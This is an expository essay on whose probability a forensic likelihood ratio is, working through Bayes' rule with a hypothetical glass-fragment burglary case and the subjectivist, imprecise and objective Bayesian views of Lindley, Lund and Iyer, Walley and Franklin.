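# Whose probability? Personal probability and Bayesian reasoning about evidence in court

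## Bayes' rule in a trial and the people who use it

Bayes' rule is a theorem of probability that relates how strongly a person believes something before hearing a piece of evidence to how strongly they should believe it afterwards. It is named after Thomas Bayes, an eighteenth-century English clergyman. Forensic scientists now use the rule to judge how much a bloodstain, a fibre or a DNA profile counts for or against a defendant.

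Statisticians disagree about what the probabilities in the rule are. Subjectivists treat each one as a personal probability, a number expressing how strongly a particular person believes a statement, given what that person knows. Taroni, Bozza and Biedermann (2021), in *The logic of inference and decision for scientific evidence*, take this view of forensic work and accept that probabilities may therefore vary from person to person. Frequentists hold that a probability is the long-run rate at which something happens, and objectivists hold that the same information should lead everyone to the same probability. The choice matters in court because many people there, including the expert witness, weigh the same evidence, and the expert often gives the others a number.

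### One update, step by step

In a hypothetical burglary, someone breaks a window to get into a house. The police later stop a man and find small fragments of glass on his clothing. A forensic scientist measures the refractive index (how strongly the glass bends light) of the fragments and of pieces of the broken window, and finds the values close. At the trial, the scientist reports this to jurors who have already heard a neighbour describe a figure in the garden and the defendant say he spent the evening at home.

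The scientist's comparison bears on two competing statements, which forensic writers call propositions:

- H1: the fragments came from the broken window.
- H2: the fragments came from some other source.

Neither is a statement about guilt. The British statistician Dennis Lindley, who worked on a case of this kind in the 1970s, did not at first distinguish the two. In *Reply to Shafer*, Lindley (1981) conceded that several windows may share one refractive index, so a true match might show only that the glass came from one of those windows.

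A juror's odds on H1 are that juror's probability of H1 divided by their probability of H2. Suppose that, after the neighbour and the defendant but before the scientist, one juror gives H1 a probability of 1/11 and H2 a probability of 10/11. The juror's prior odds are then 0.1, or 1 to 10. Next the juror asks how probable the scientist's finding would be under each proposition. Measurements on tiny fragments scatter, so perhaps a match this close would turn up half the time if the glass did come from the window, and one time in 200 if it came from elsewhere. The first figure divided by the second is the likelihood ratio, here 0.5/0.005 = 100. In its odds form, Bayes' rule is

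$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{likelihood ratio} \times \text{prior odds}$$

and the juror's posterior odds, the odds after the evidence, are 100 × 0.1 = 10. Dividing odds by one plus the odds gives back a probability: 10/11, or about 0.91.

That last conversion works only if H1 and H2 cover every possibility, as they do for a single fragment. With two fragments, one might come from the window and the other from somewhere else. Aitken (2018) points out in *Bayesian Hierarchical Random Effects Models in Forensic Science* that when the propositions leave out a possibility, the rule still gives the factor by which the ratio has changed, but the ratio does not determine the two probabilities.

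The calculation uses only the ratio of the two probabilities of the evidence. The answer would be the same if the juror had put them at 0.0005 and 0.000005. Glenn Shafer, a critic of Lindley's method, thought it unsatisfactory to compare two such small numbers. Lindley replied that nearly everything that happens to anyone is improbable in this sense. If there were only ten possible names, the list of names in a class of eight students would have a probability of one in a hundred million. The list doesn't surprise the lecturer, because no rival hypothesis makes it much more probable.

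"Prior" means prior to this item of evidence, so the juror can repeat the step as the trial goes on. If an alibi witness testifies next and the juror gives that testimony a likelihood ratio of 0.2, the odds fall from 10 to 2. The juror must assess the second ratio taking the first item as known, because two pieces of evidence may overlap. For example, a witness who had already read about the glass would add less than one who had not.

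The juror supplied both the prior odds of 0.1 and the likelihood ratio of 100. Lund and Iyer (2022) use the same numbers in *Bayesian Reasoning and Evidence Communication* to argue that the laws of probability are "if-then" statements: if a person's prior odds are 0.1 and their likelihood ratio is 100, then their posterior odds should be 10. Someone with different prior odds but the same likelihood ratio will reach different posterior odds. In Aitken's illustration with a likelihood ratio of 1,000, prior odds of 1 to 10,000 become 1 to 10, which still favours the defence, while even odds become 1,000 to 1.

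### A subscript for the person

If the inputs come from a person, the notation ought to show which person. Lindley (2000), in *The Philosophy of Statistics*, added a letter K to his formulas for the knowledge of whoever makes the judgement, and held that "it is incorrect to refer to the probability; only to yours". Lund and Iyer, statisticians at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, go a step further and mark both the probability and the background information with the person's label. Let J stand for a juror and X for the expert. The juror's rule is

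$$\frac{\Pr_J(H_1 \mid E, I_J)}{\Pr_J(H_2 \mid E, I_J)} = \frac{\Pr_J(E \mid H_1, I_J)}{\Pr_J(E \mid H_2, I_J)} \times \frac{\Pr_J(H_1 \mid I_J)}{\Pr_J(H_2 \mid I_J)}$$

and the expert's is

$$\frac{\Pr_X(H_1 \mid E, I_X)}{\Pr_X(H_2 \mid E, I_X)} = \frac{\Pr_X(E \mid H_1, I_X)}{\Pr_X(E \mid H_2, I_X)} \times \frac{\Pr_X(H_1 \mid I_X)}{\Pr_X(H_2 \mid I_X)}$$

The vertical bar means "given", E is the evidence, and I is everything the person takes as given when assigning the probability. For the expert, Lund and Iyer include training, laboratory procedures, perceived incentives and the choice of a statistical model in I. They dislike calling all of this "information", because other people might dispute some of it. Strictly speaking, E also needs a subscript, because the expert has the measurements while the juror has only what he or she took in of the expert's testimony about them.

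Each equation is complete. The expert can have prior odds on where the glass came from, even if court practice discourages the expert from announcing them, and the juror can have a likelihood ratio, even a vague one. Some invented numbers for the burglary show how far coherent people may differ:

| Person | Prior odds | Likelihood ratio | Posterior odds | Probability of H1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
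| First juror | 0.1 | 100 | 10 | 0.91 |
| Second juror, who believed the defendant's account | 0.01 | 100 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Third juror, a glazier who thinks most local windows came from one supplier | 0.1 | 20 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Expert, who has heard none of the other evidence | 0.002 | 500 | 1 | 0.50 |

Every row satisfies Bayes' rule, which constrains the numbers within a row but doesn't require different rows to agree. The third juror therefore makes no arithmetic error by ending at 0.67 when the first ends at 0.91.

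Textbooks usually print the formula without subscripts, so readers cannot tell whether its terms belong to one person or several. Even Lindley left the K out of his notation when he discussed criminal law in the same paper. The omission is harmless to someone who already reads every probability as "yours". But a juror who sees the bare formula for the first time and hears an expert announce "the" likelihood ratio may well combine the expert's ratio with their own prior odds. Lund and Iyer call this mixture the hybrid equation.

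A single burglary case can easily involve a dozen or more owners of probabilities:

- the prosecution's expert, who measured the glass and chose the data to compare it with;
- an expert for the defence, who may look at the same measurements and prefer another statistical model;
- each juror, taken singly;
- the judge, who in some courts finds the facts and in many passes sentence;
- the lawyers on each side and the defendant, who have to make choices about charges and pleas before any trial begins;
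- the judges of an appeal court, who mostly work from a written record.

These people differ in what they know as well as in how they judge it. The defendant presumably knows whether he broke the window. Lindley notes that a court may use previous convictions in sentencing that it could not always use in deciding guilt, so a judge's background information I can include facts that the jurors' must not. Mortera and Dawid (2008) observe in *Probability and Evidence* that evidence of a DNA database search is usually inadmissible, so the jury will usually not hear that the police found a suspect that way.

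### Frequencies, and two different mistakes

A relative frequency is the number of cases of a certain kind out of the total number examined. In 1933 the Dominion Laboratory in New Zealand examined splinters from the corner of an attaché case with which the accused had allegedly smashed a shop window. Curran, Hicks and Buckleton (2000), in *Forensic Interpretation of Glass Evidence*, report that of 65 glass samples the laboratory had previously encountered, only one matched the splinters in all respects, and that one was the shop window. Anyone can check such a count, and it is the same for everyone.

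A juror needs a different probability, one that concerns these splinters on this attaché case, supposing they came from somewhere other than the shop. To base it on the laboratory's collection, someone has to judge that stray glass on an attaché case resembles the glass that happens to reach a laboratory, and people can reasonably disagree about that. For guilt itself, there is no collection to count. Taroni and colleagues argue that events at issue in court are singular, and that nobody can specify the long sequence of similar trials needed to find a rate of guilt. Frequentists have answers to this, but on either view a count is not the same as a belief about a single case.

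A frequency can also mislead because it covers only half of the likelihood ratio. Curran and colleagues imagine that witnesses see a man shoulder-charge six windows. Thirty minutes later the police arrest a suspect in a black jersey of a kind that holds glass well, and find two fragments on it, both matching one of the windows. Suppose 1% of glass would match. A man who had charged six windows should have collected far more glass than that, so the finding is improbable under H1 too. The likelihood ratio may therefore be far below 100, even though the 1% quoted alone sounds like evidence for the prosecution.

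The best-known error is transposing the conditional, or the prosecutor's fallacy, which means taking the probability of the evidence given a proposition for the probability of the proposition given the evidence. In the English trial of Sally Clark for killing her two babies, a medical witness put the probability that both would die of natural causes at 1 in 73 million. The figure was badly flawed. Mortera and Dawid use it to show how easily a listener can mistake "the probability that the babies died by innocent means" for the probability that the mother is innocent. The jury convicted her, and many commentators think this mistake strongly influenced the verdict, though nobody outside the jury room can know. The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction in 2003.

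A toy case that Mortera and Dawid take from the legal writer Richard Eggleston shows how large the error can be. One of the 101 people on an island has committed a murder and left a trace with a characteristic that a random islander has with probability 0.004. The police arrest an islander at random, and he has the characteristic. The prosecutor subtracts 0.004 from 1 and claims a 99.6% probability of guilt. But the likelihood ratio is 1/0.004 = 250, and the prior odds of guilt are 1 to 100 because nothing else distinguishes the islanders. Multiplying the two, as Bayes' rule requires, gives posterior odds of 2.5 to 1, a probability of about 71%.

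Transposing the conditional and failing to say whose probability a number is are separate mistakes. An expert who testifies that "the probability of this match, if the glass came from elsewhere, is 1 in 200" has the conditional the right way round but has not said whose probability it is. A juror who thinks "only one window in 200 matches, so I am 99.5% sure it was his" has named the owner but transposed the conditional. Transposition is wrong whoever does it, because it breaks the rules within one person's own set of probabilities. A probability with no named owner may be correct, but leaving out the owner makes it easier to combine figures that belong to different rows of the table.

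### How the rule reached the forensic laboratory

The reasoning is older than modern forensic science. Aitken traces it to the Dreyfus case in France at the end of the nineteenth century. Experts on a disputed document in that case declined to state the probability of forgery. They wrote that they could not know the prior probability and could say only how many times greater the odds had become. I. J. Good and Alan Turing used the same ideas to break codes at Bletchley Park in the Second World War. In 1970, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism*, Finkelstein and Fairley gave one of the first systematic accounts of using Bayes' theorem to help weigh trial evidence.

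The landmark for forensic science was a 1977 paper on window glass, Lindley's *Problem in Forensic Science*. Ian Evett, then a young document examiner at Britain's Forensic Science Service, had asked Lindley for a consistent way to evaluate glass fragments. According to Curran and colleagues, Lindley remarked that the solution was Bayesian, and Lindley (1977) worked it out for refractive indices. Before this, examiners had tended to ask first whether two samples matched and then how common such glass was. Colin Aitken, a doctoral student at the time, recalls in the Centre for Statistics' *Member Profiles* that the paper combined similarity and rarity in a single likelihood ratio, and that it inspired him and others to do the same for other kinds of data. By the early 1980s Evett and several colleagues were using an approximate version in casework. It kept a separate match-or-no-match step,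 which other researchers removed only in the mid-1990s.

Accounts of Lindley's scheme differ on whose likelihood ratio is used. Lund and Iyer (2016), in *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence*, summarise his 1977 work as having the decision maker multiply her own prior odds by her own likelihood ratio. Lindley described his advice differently in the reply to Shafer, four years after the 1977 work. He said the scientist should give the probabilities of the evidence assuming guilt and assuming innocence, and the jury should take their ratio and multiply it by the odds it had without the forensic evidence. In the notation above, the likelihood ratio is marked J in the first account and X in the second.

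## Why subjectivists hold that every probability belongs to a person

The labels J and X presuppose that a likelihood ratio has an owner. Subjectivists reach that conclusion in four steps:

1. A number can measure how uncertain a person is about a statement.
2. A person's numbers must obey the rules of probability.
3. Those rules restrict which numbers one person can hold together, but they do not supply the numbers.
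4. A probability is therefore incomplete until one knows whose it is.

### Measuring uncertainty against an urn

Lindley wanted to put numbers on beliefs because people rarely face one uncertainty at a time. The juror in the burglary case must combine doubts about the neighbour, the alibi and the glass. Numbers can be combined by addition and multiplication, but there is no agreed rule for combining phrases like "fairly likely". In *Understanding Uncertainty*, Lindley compares numerical beliefs with the scores out of 100 that critics give to wines. Experts rightly object that one number cannot capture everything about a wine, but the scores still help a panel to compare bottles.

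All measurement compares a thing with a standard. Lindley's standard for probability is an urn of balls, as nearly identical as engineers can make them, some of which are red. Someone draws one ball. Lindley calls the draw random for you if you would be equally happy with a prize that depends on ball 57 or on ball 12, and likewise for any other pair of balls. To measure your probability for a statement such as "the fragments came from the broken window", you imagine changing the number of red balls until you are exactly as unsure of the statement as of drawing a red ball. If that happens at 30 red balls out of 100, your probability is 0.30. An urn of 1,000 balls would allow finer steps.

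The procedure needs only one draw, so it applies to an event that happens once, such as a particular burglary. In *The Decisional Nature of Probability and Plausibility Assessments in Juridical Evidence*, Biedermann and Vuille (2018) recommend it to lawyers partly for this reason. They quote Lindley's remark that the urn "can go up in smoke" after the draw.

Prizes can distort the comparison. In Lindley's example, the event is a nuclear explosion within 50 miles of you, and a £10,000 prize is worth less to someone fleeing from radiation than to someone who has just seen a red ball drawn from an urn. A defendant's brother would have similar trouble with a prize that depends on the defendant's guilt. Lindley assumes that people can separate how unsure they are from how much they care. He also assumes that they would wish to measure their uncertainty accurately if they knew how, but not that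 they can. People can likewise believe that there is a distance to the moon without being able to measure it. Biedermann and Vuille report that experimenters have used a comparison of this kind to obtain probabilities from prospective jurors.

The medical statistician Peter Armitage, in the discussion published with Lindley's paper, rejected even this first step. He thought many uncertainties call for argument and further investigation instead of a number. When Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill began their study of smoking and lung cancer, published in 1950, they had a hunch that air pollution was the more likely cause. Armitage saw no purpose in quantifying that hunch and using it in Bayes' theorem, and thought they did better to examine each possible bias in turn.

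This describes well how scientists work when they can wait for another study. A jury cannot wait, and Armitage conceded that for "decisions and verdicts a Bayesian approach seems essential", although it might not need to be fully quantitative. He and Lindley therefore disagree less about jury trials than about research.

### From coloured balls to Bayes' rule

Suppose an urn of 100 balls has 30 red ones and 20 blue ones. The proportion that are red or blue is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5, which illustrates the addition rule for events that cannot both happen. Suppose also that 12 of the red balls have spots. By the multiplication rule, the proportion that are both red and spotted is the proportion that are red times the proportion of red balls that are spotted, or 30/100 × 12/30 = 12/100. These two rules, together with the requirement that every probability lie between 0 and 1, are the rules of probability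 for a finite number of events.

Bayes' rule needs nothing more. By the multiplication rule, a person's probability that H1 and the evidence E are both true can be written in two ways:

$$\Pr(H_1)\Pr(E \mid H_1) = \Pr(E)\Pr(H_1 \mid E)$$

The same holds for H2. Dividing one equation by the other removes Pr(E) and leaves the odds form of the rule.

Proportions of balls obey these rules by arithmetic, but beliefs about burglaries obey them only if a person's comparisons fit together. One of Lindley's assumptions says that if A1 is more likely than B1, and A2 is more likely than B2, then "A1 or A2" is more likely than "B1 or B2", provided that A1 and A2 cannot both happen and neither can B1 and B2. He imagines somebody guessing who will come through a door next. This person thinks a white woman more likely than a white man, and a non-white woman more likely than a non-white man, but thinks a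 man more likely than a woman. Most people who caught themselves thinking this would feel foolish and change their minds, and Lindley intends people to react the same way to breaking any of his assumptions.

Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, had reached the same rules in 1926 by asking how people should make decisions when they are uncertain. One of his ideas was to measure a person's belief by what they will do. Bayesian Spectacles' *A Free Course Book on Bayesian Inference* illustrates this with a traveller who is not quite sure of the way to her hotel. The farthest she would walk to ask a farmer for directions measures her doubt. According to Lindley, Ramsey's work went unappreciated until 1954, when the American statistician Leonard Savage asked the same question, started from different but related assumptions, and also arrived at probability.

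### Bets that lose whatever happens

The best-known argument for the rules uses bets. According to Mayo-Wilson's *Three Paths to Subjective Probability* (2013), Ramsey invented it and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti made it famous. For each event, you name a price for a ticket that pays 1 if the event occurs. You must be willing to either buy or sell at that price, which serves as your probability.

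Suppose a juror sets a price of 0.6 on a ticket that pays 1 if the defendant is guilty, and 0.6 on a ticket that pays 1 if the defendant is innocent. A bookmaker sells the juror both tickets for 1.2. Exactly one of them pays, so the juror loses 0.2 whether or not the defendant is guilty. If the juror had priced each ticket at 0.4, the bookmaker would have bought both for 0.8 and collected 1. The juror avoids a sure loss only if the two prices add up to 1.

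The other rules follow in the same way. Someone who names a price of 1.5 will pay 1.5 for a ticket that can never return more than 1. If A and B cannot both happen, someone whose price for "A or B" differs from the sum of their prices for A and for B will lose to a bookmaker who trades the combined ticket against the two separate ones. Statisticians call a set of probabilities coherent if it obeys the rules. Conversely, no bookmaker can construct a sure loss out of coherent prices, a result Mayo-Wilson credits to the mathematicians Lehman and Kemeny, who proved it in 1955. The American statistician Joseph Kadane, whom Lund and Iyer quote at length, bases his account of probability on avoiding sure loss.

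A bookmaker might not take the sure profit that an incoherent person's odds allow, because another bet can have a higher expected profit. Mayo-Wilson supposes that someone offers odds of 2 to 1 that aliens will land tomorrow and also 2 to 1 that they won't. A bookmaker with 2 euros to stake can put one on each outcome and be certain of a profit of 1 euro. But a bookmaker who thinks the landing has a probability of 0.001 would do better to stake both euros on there being no landing, for an expected profit of almost 4 euros.

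So the threat of actual loss is weak, and it is even weaker in court, where nobody takes bets on guilt and no later announcement would settle them. But the juror who assigns a probability of 0.6 to each side still holds inconsistent opinions, because together they value a certain payment of 1 at 1.2, which is a mistake even if nobody bets.

### Penalties for stated probabilities

De Finetti's second argument uses penalties rather than an opponent. You state a number x for an event and later receive a penalty of (x − 1)² if the event is true or x² if it is false. Penalties for different events add up, and you want a small total.

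The same incoherent juror states 0.6 for guilt and 0.6 for innocence. If the defendant is guilty, the total penalty is (0.6 − 1)² + 0.6² = 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52. If the defendant is innocent, the two terms swap and the total is again 0.52. Stating 0.5 and 0.5 would have guaranteed the juror a smaller penalty, 0.50 in either case, without learning anything more about the case. De Finetti showed that for every incoherent set of numbers there is a coherent set that receives a smaller penalty whatever turns out to be true. Lindley adds that any other score used in place of the squared penalty also leads to probability or to some function of it, apart from a few scores with ridiculous consequences.

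The squared penalty also rewards honesty. If your real probability is p and you state a, your expected penalty is

$$p(1-a)^2 + (1-p)a^2 = p(1-p) + (a-p)^2$$

which is smallest when a equals p. Biedermann and Vuille work this out for a person who believes 0.5. Stating 0.5 has an expected penalty of 0.25, stating 0.3 raises it to 0.29, and stating 0.8 raises it to 0.34. A penalty equal to the plain distance between the stated number and the truth would not have this property. Somebody who believed 0.7 would expect a penalty of 0.42 for saying so and only 0.30 for claiming to be certain.

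Biedermann and Vuille use the squared penalty to answer the complaint that personal probability permits wild guessing. Over n questions, a person who answers 0 or 1 at random and is right half the time collects a total penalty of n/2, while one who always answers 0.5 collects n/4. They accept that a court seldom learns the truth and so could not impose the penalties. But they reply that the expected penalty depends only on what the person believes, so anyone can see why an honest statement is best without waiting for the outcome. They are right about honesty, but checking whether someone's honest probabilities are any good still requires outcomes. That is why the method suits weather forecasters, who Lindley mentions have trained with it.

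### How much the rules leave open

None of these arguments gives a probability to a person who doesn't already have one. For example, the excerpt on coin tossing from Lindley's *Understanding Uncertainty* explains that you don't have to believe in heads and tails equally, but if you do, each must have probability one half, because the two probabilities add up to 1.

The restrictions become tighter as a person commits to more numbers. Lindley gives an example with four probabilities, which can be presented as a juror's opinions about an identity parade. The juror thinks the neighbour would pick out the defendant with probability 0.7 if the defendant had been in the garden and 0.4 if he had not. The juror also expects to give a probability of 0.5 that the defendant was there if the neighbour picks him out, and 0.3 if the neighbour does not.

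These opinions conflict. Picking him out has a likelihood ratio of 0.7/0.4 = 1.75, so to end at even odds, the juror must have started at odds of 1/1.75, a probability of about 0.36. Not picking him out has a likelihood ratio of 0.3/0.6 = 0.5, which lowers that starting probability to about 0.22, but the juror had said 0.3. To be coherent, the juror must change at least one of the four numbers. Coherence does not determine which, and a juror who reconsiders the neighbour's eyesight may revise the numbers differently from one who reconsiders the defendant.

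Kadane acknowledges that coherence guarantees little, since a person can coherently believe that the moon is made of green cheese. He thinks anyone who states probabilities must explain the reasons for them, and that readers will heed the conclusions only to the extent that they find those reasons persuasive.

### Three people and one coin

Lund and Iyer show how far coherent people can differ even when they share all the data. In their example, a mechanical device tosses a coin eight times and the results, in order, are HHHHHTTT. Three people, A, B and C, each give a probability that the ninth toss will be heads.

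A is sure from the start that the device is fair and that the tosses do not affect one another. Her answer is 0.5, and the eight results do not change it.

B does not know how the device behaves. He assumes that every toss has the same chance of heads, and at first he treats all values of that chance from 0 to 1 as equally credible. For a person who starts this way, the probability of heads after h heads in n tosses is (h + 1)/(n + 2). B has seen five heads in eight tosses, so his answer is 6/10 = 0.6.

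C suspects that the device drifts, so that each result depends on the one before. She uses one chance, p, for heads after a head and another, q, for heads after a tail, and starts by treating all values of each as equally credible. The eighth toss was a tail, so her answer depends on q. Only the seventh and eighth tosses followed a tail, and both were tails. Applying B's formula to those two tosses gives (0 + 1)/(2 + 2) = 1/4.

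The first toss complicates this, because C did not see the toss before it. If that unseen toss was a head, her answer stays at 1/4. If it was a tail, one of the three tosses that followed a tail was a head, and her answer becomes 2/5. Before seeing the eight results, C thought the unseen toss was equally likely to be a head or a tail. Lund and Iyer keep those even odds and average 1/4 and 2/5 to get 0.325.

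But the eight results are themselves evidence about the unseen toss, and Bayes' rule requires C to use them. If the unseen toss was a head, then five heads and one tail followed heads, and two tails followed tails. Averaged over all values of p and q, the probability of the record is

$$\int_0^1 p^5(1-p)\,dp \times \int_0^1 (1-q)^2\,dq = \frac{1}{42} \times \frac{1}{3} = \frac{1}{126}$$

If the unseen toss was a tail, then four heads and one tail followed heads, and one head and two tails followed tails:

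$$\int_0^1 p^4(1-p)\,dp \times \int_0^1 q(1-q)^2\,dq = \frac{1}{30} \times \frac{1}{12} = \frac{1}{360}$$

The likelihood ratio in favour of an unseen head is 360/126, or 20/7. Starting from even odds, C should now give the unseen head a probability of 20/27 and the unseen tail 7/27. Her probability of heads on the ninth toss is then

$$\frac{20}{27} \times \frac{1}{4} + \frac{7}{27} \times \frac{2}{5} = \frac{13}{45} \approx 0.289$$

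The correction moves C further from the other two, so the example works slightly better. It also shows how easily people can miss an incoherence in their own numbers, since Lund and Iyer present 0.325 as the result of applying Bayes' rule correctly.

Lund and Iyer conclude that nobody can label any of the three incorrect. A is the hardest to defend. Lindley mentions a stricter version of the rules that includes what he calls Cromwell's rule, under which only a logical consequence of what you know may have probability 1. A breaks this rule by being certain that the device is fair. If the device went on to produce 500 heads in 800 tosses, she would still say 0.5, while B would say 501/802, or about 0.62. But B is just as certain that the tosses are independent, and C is just as certain that only the previous toss matters. Everyone who calculates with a model assumes something that another person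 might doubt.

### Lindley's "you"

If the same eight results can lead coherent people to 0.5, 0.6 and 0.289, then "the probability of heads" does not refer to a single number. This is why Lindley insists on "yours". Addressing the reader as "you" is older than his work. *Your uncertainty, your probability, your decision* (Biedermann, 2013) traces the practice through de Finetti to I. J. Good, and notes that Savage preferred "Thou".

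To a subjectivist, a probability describes "only a relationship between you and that world", as Lindley writes in *The Philosophy of Statistics*. A change in either you or the world can alter it. It is not a property of a coin or a crime, but it is also not simply a report on somebody's psychology, because it responds to evidence about the coin or the crime. Biedermann and Vuille give the example of a planned crewed moon landing. An engineer on the project and a member of the public will have different probabilities of success, and each may be able to justify their own. They are not both trying to guess some third number. Some statisticians hold that identical information would remove such differences, but people in a courtroom rarely have identical information.

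De Finetti concluded that if a probability expresses your own uncertainty, "I don't know what the probability is" makes no sense as an answer, because it means you don't know your own opinion. Biedermann and Vuille agree and suspect that people who say it are reluctant to commit themselves in public or have obligations that prevent it. They may be right about some witnesses, but a person can also have an opinion too vague to settle on a single probability, and it seems harsh to call that evasion.

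When a statistician does the calculating in Lindley's scheme, the "you" who holds the probabilities is the client, meaning the scientist, lawyer or official who brought the problem. Lindley wrote that statisticians "are not masters in their own house". Their task is to put the client's uncertainties into numbers, check that they cohere, and compute with them. He thought it stupid to ask what prior probabilities suit the variance σ² in a formula, since σ is only a Greek letter. A statistician should instead ask the client something like how much blood pressure varies among healthy middle-aged men in England. When the statistician David Cox objected that his personal probability about the dangers of mobile phones would interest nobody else, Lindley replied that the numbers should come from clients with informed views.

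The rule is awkward to apply in a trial. If the jurors are the clients, a calculation about the glass should express their uncertainty, so somebody would first have to ask them how much they think window glass varies and how far they trust the laboratory. No court arranges this, and the forensic scientist usually builds the model without meeting the jurors. The result expresses the judgement of the scientist or of whoever designed the model. Lindley allowed "you" to be a group that makes a collective decision, but he excluded people without a common purpose, and a prosecution expert and a sceptical juror may well lack one.

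### One number or two

George Barnard, a British statistician and friend of Lindley's, attacked the rule that a person's probabilities for a hypothesis and its denial must add up to 1. A statistical hypothesis gives a probability for the evidence, but its bare denial does not. For example, "the glass did not come from this window" gives no probability for the match until someone specifies where else the glass might have come from. Lindley answered that all probabilities are conditional on the list of hypotheses under consideration, and that a new hypothesis changes the condition. This keeps each set of probabilities coherent. But if the defence suggests mid-trial that the fragments came from a broken bottle, a juror who had never thought of bottles must reconsider the whole list, and the rules of probability do not determine how much belief to move to the new hypothesis.

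A more radical proposal came from Peter Walley, who in 1991 built a theory in which a person has two numbers for each event, a lower and an upper probability. The sure-loss argument requires you to name one price at which you would both buy and sell a ticket, but Walley's theory allows a gap between the two prices. A juror might pay up to 0.3 for the ticket on guilt, insist on at least 0.6 before selling it, and decline to trade in between. The same juror would then pay up to 0.4 for the ticket on innocence and sell it for at least 0.7. Buying both tickets would cost at most 0.7 and return 1, and selling both would bring in at least 1.3 and cost 1. No bookmaker can construct a sure loss from these prices, so the argument from bets does not by itself show that anyone must have a single number. The philosopher Patrick Suppes had also observed, in *The Measurement of Belief*, that the standard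 theories of Ramsey, de Finetti, Savage and their successors almost uniformly guarantee a unique set of probabilities, and he looked for inexact alternatives.

Lindley called Walley's critique a fine one but thought it unnecessary to use a pair of probabilities. He had never met a problem where a single probability worked badly and a pair worked well, and he preferred the simpler theory. He also held that a probability already contains a measure of its own precision. One way to understand this is that two people can give the same probability for the coin's next toss but would revise it by different amounts after seeing the result. B's 0.6 rests on eight tosses, and one more head would raise it to 7/11, or 0.636. Someone who had reached 0.6 by B's method after 998 tosses would move only to 601/1001, or 0.6004.

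Biedermann and Vuille add Lindley's argument that beliefs about one's own beliefs lead to an infinite regress, and that a person who cannot settle on one number cannot settle on two. The regress is a difficulty for anyone who puts a probability on a probability. It is less of one for Walley's juror, who has no belief about a hidden exact number and simply declines some bets. Giving two numbers is also not always harder than giving one, since many people who could not choose between 0.43 and 0.47 would readily say "somewhere between 0.3 and 0.6". Forensic scientists still disagree, with some reporting intervals and others insisting on a single value.

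Whichever side is right, the pair of numbers belongs to a person just as a single number does. Another juror might buy at 0.1 and sell at 0.9. Walley's objection therefore challenges the claim that uncertainty is always a single probability, but not the argument that every probability belongs to someone.

### Coherent but wrong

John Nelder, another British statistician, accepted most of what Lindley said about the mathematics but denied that it was enough for science. He wrote that a person can be "coherent and wrong" because the world may not be as that person assumed. The green-cheese believer is an extreme case. A more worrying case for a court is a juror who gives a probability of 0.99 to guilt because the defendant has a tattooed face, and whose probabilities still satisfy all the rules of probability.

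Critics often told Lindley that a personal probability could be wrong. He challenged them to define "wrong" and replied that if you express your beliefs coherently, you are never wrong on the evidence you have. Later evidence may show that you were mistaken, in which case you update, but frequentists are also sometimes wrong in hindsight. De Finetti likewise held that a new probability after new evidence does not correct the old one, which was right for what the person knew at the time.

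The reply works for a forecaster who gave rain a probability of 0.2, who made no mistake merely because it rained. It works less well for the juror with the theory about tattoos, who has the same evidence as everyone else and reads it badly. Lindley's own writing provides a standard for criticising such a person. He says that nobody would think much of a forecaster who predicted rain on 5% of days when it rained on 20%. He also complains that physicists' estimates of the gravitational constant have usually fallen outside the margins of error stated by earlier physicists, who would have done badly under a penalty score. He meant this complaint as a criticism of frequentist methods, but anyone who states probabilities can be scored in the same way, even if their probabilities are coherent.

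Applying that standard requires a series of cases in which the truth eventually becomes known. Weather forecasters get a new case every day, and a laboratory can test its examiners on samples whose source it already knows. A juror normally decides a single case and never learns whether the verdict was right.

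## Whether the same information should give everyone the same probability

Scoring a juror's probabilities requires many cases in which the truth is known. Objectivists offer a standard that applies to a single case, even when the truth is unknown. They hold that a body of evidence supports a proposition to a definite degree, whoever is considering it, and that a reasonable person believes the proposition to that degree. On this view, the juror who is 99% sure of guilt because the defendant has a tattooed face is more confident than the evidence supports, even if the juror's probabilities are coherent and the defendant is guilty.

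### Probability as a relation between evidence and conclusion

The economist John Maynard Keynes first stated this view clearly in 1921, in his *Treatise on Probability*. The geophysicist Harold Jeffreys and the physicist Edwin Jaynes developed it for use in science. Jaynes agreed with de Finetti that a probability describes someone's state of knowledge, and Taroni, Garbolino and colleagues cite Jaynes for this claim in *Reconciliation of subjective probabilities and frequencies in forensic science* (2018). But Jaynes also required that people in the same state of knowledge assign the same probabilities. Probabilities can therefore exist only in minds and still be the same for everyone who has the same knowledge.

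The mathematician James Franklin argues that in law, the same information should give everyone the same probability. In *The Objective Bayesian Conceptualisation of Proof and Reference Class Problems* (2011), he compares the relation between evidence and conclusion to that between axioms and theorems, except that it is less conclusive. In one argument, he imagines a tribe, now extinct, whose members trusted a theory more when its predictions failed. When they looked for bison in a field and found none, they returned every day with high hopes.

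A subjectivist would condemn the tribe too. If a hypothesis h implies some evidence e, then Pr(e | h) = 1, and Bayes' rule gives

$$\Pr(h \mid e) = \frac{\Pr(h)}{\Pr(e)}$$

which is larger than Pr(h) unless e was already certain or h already impossible. Anyone who updates coherently will trust a theory more when its predictions succeed, so the bison do not help to choose between the two views.

Franklin gives the example of an air passenger who knows only that the vast majority of flights land safely. The passenger should be confident that this flight will land safely too, an inference Franklin calls the proportional syllogism. If all flights land safely, it follows by logic that this one will, and it would be odd if logic gave no support to that conclusion once the proportion fell slightly below 100%. Yet coherence alone lets the passenger accept the statistic and still give a crash a probability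 of one half. Franklin adds that mathematicians weigh evidence for unproved conjectures. Assuming that nature is uniform cannot connect that evidence to the conjecture, so he concludes that the connection must be logical.

Courts have good reasons to like the view that the same information should give everyone the same probability. If the evidence supports guilt to a fixed degree and the standard of proof is also fixed, a verdict is either right or wrong on the evidence, and two defendants who face the same evidence should get the same verdict, even from different juries. *In Defence of Subjectivity* (Bozza, Taroni and Aitken, 2026) argues for the opposite view but acknowledges that many legal scholars fear inconsistent outcomes if judges may start from different prior odds.

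The objective view also makes sense of rules that exclude evidence. Under Australia's Evidence Act 1995, a criminal court must refuse to admit prosecution evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice to the defendant outweighs its probative value. Franklin takes probative value to be how strongly the evidence really supports the conclusion, and prejudice to be one way people's beliefs may depart from that degree of support. A subjectivist could say instead that the judge excludes evidence when jurors would probably give it a likelihood ratio far from the judge's own. That may describe what judges do, but the only reason it gives for preferring the judge's ratio is the judge's authority.

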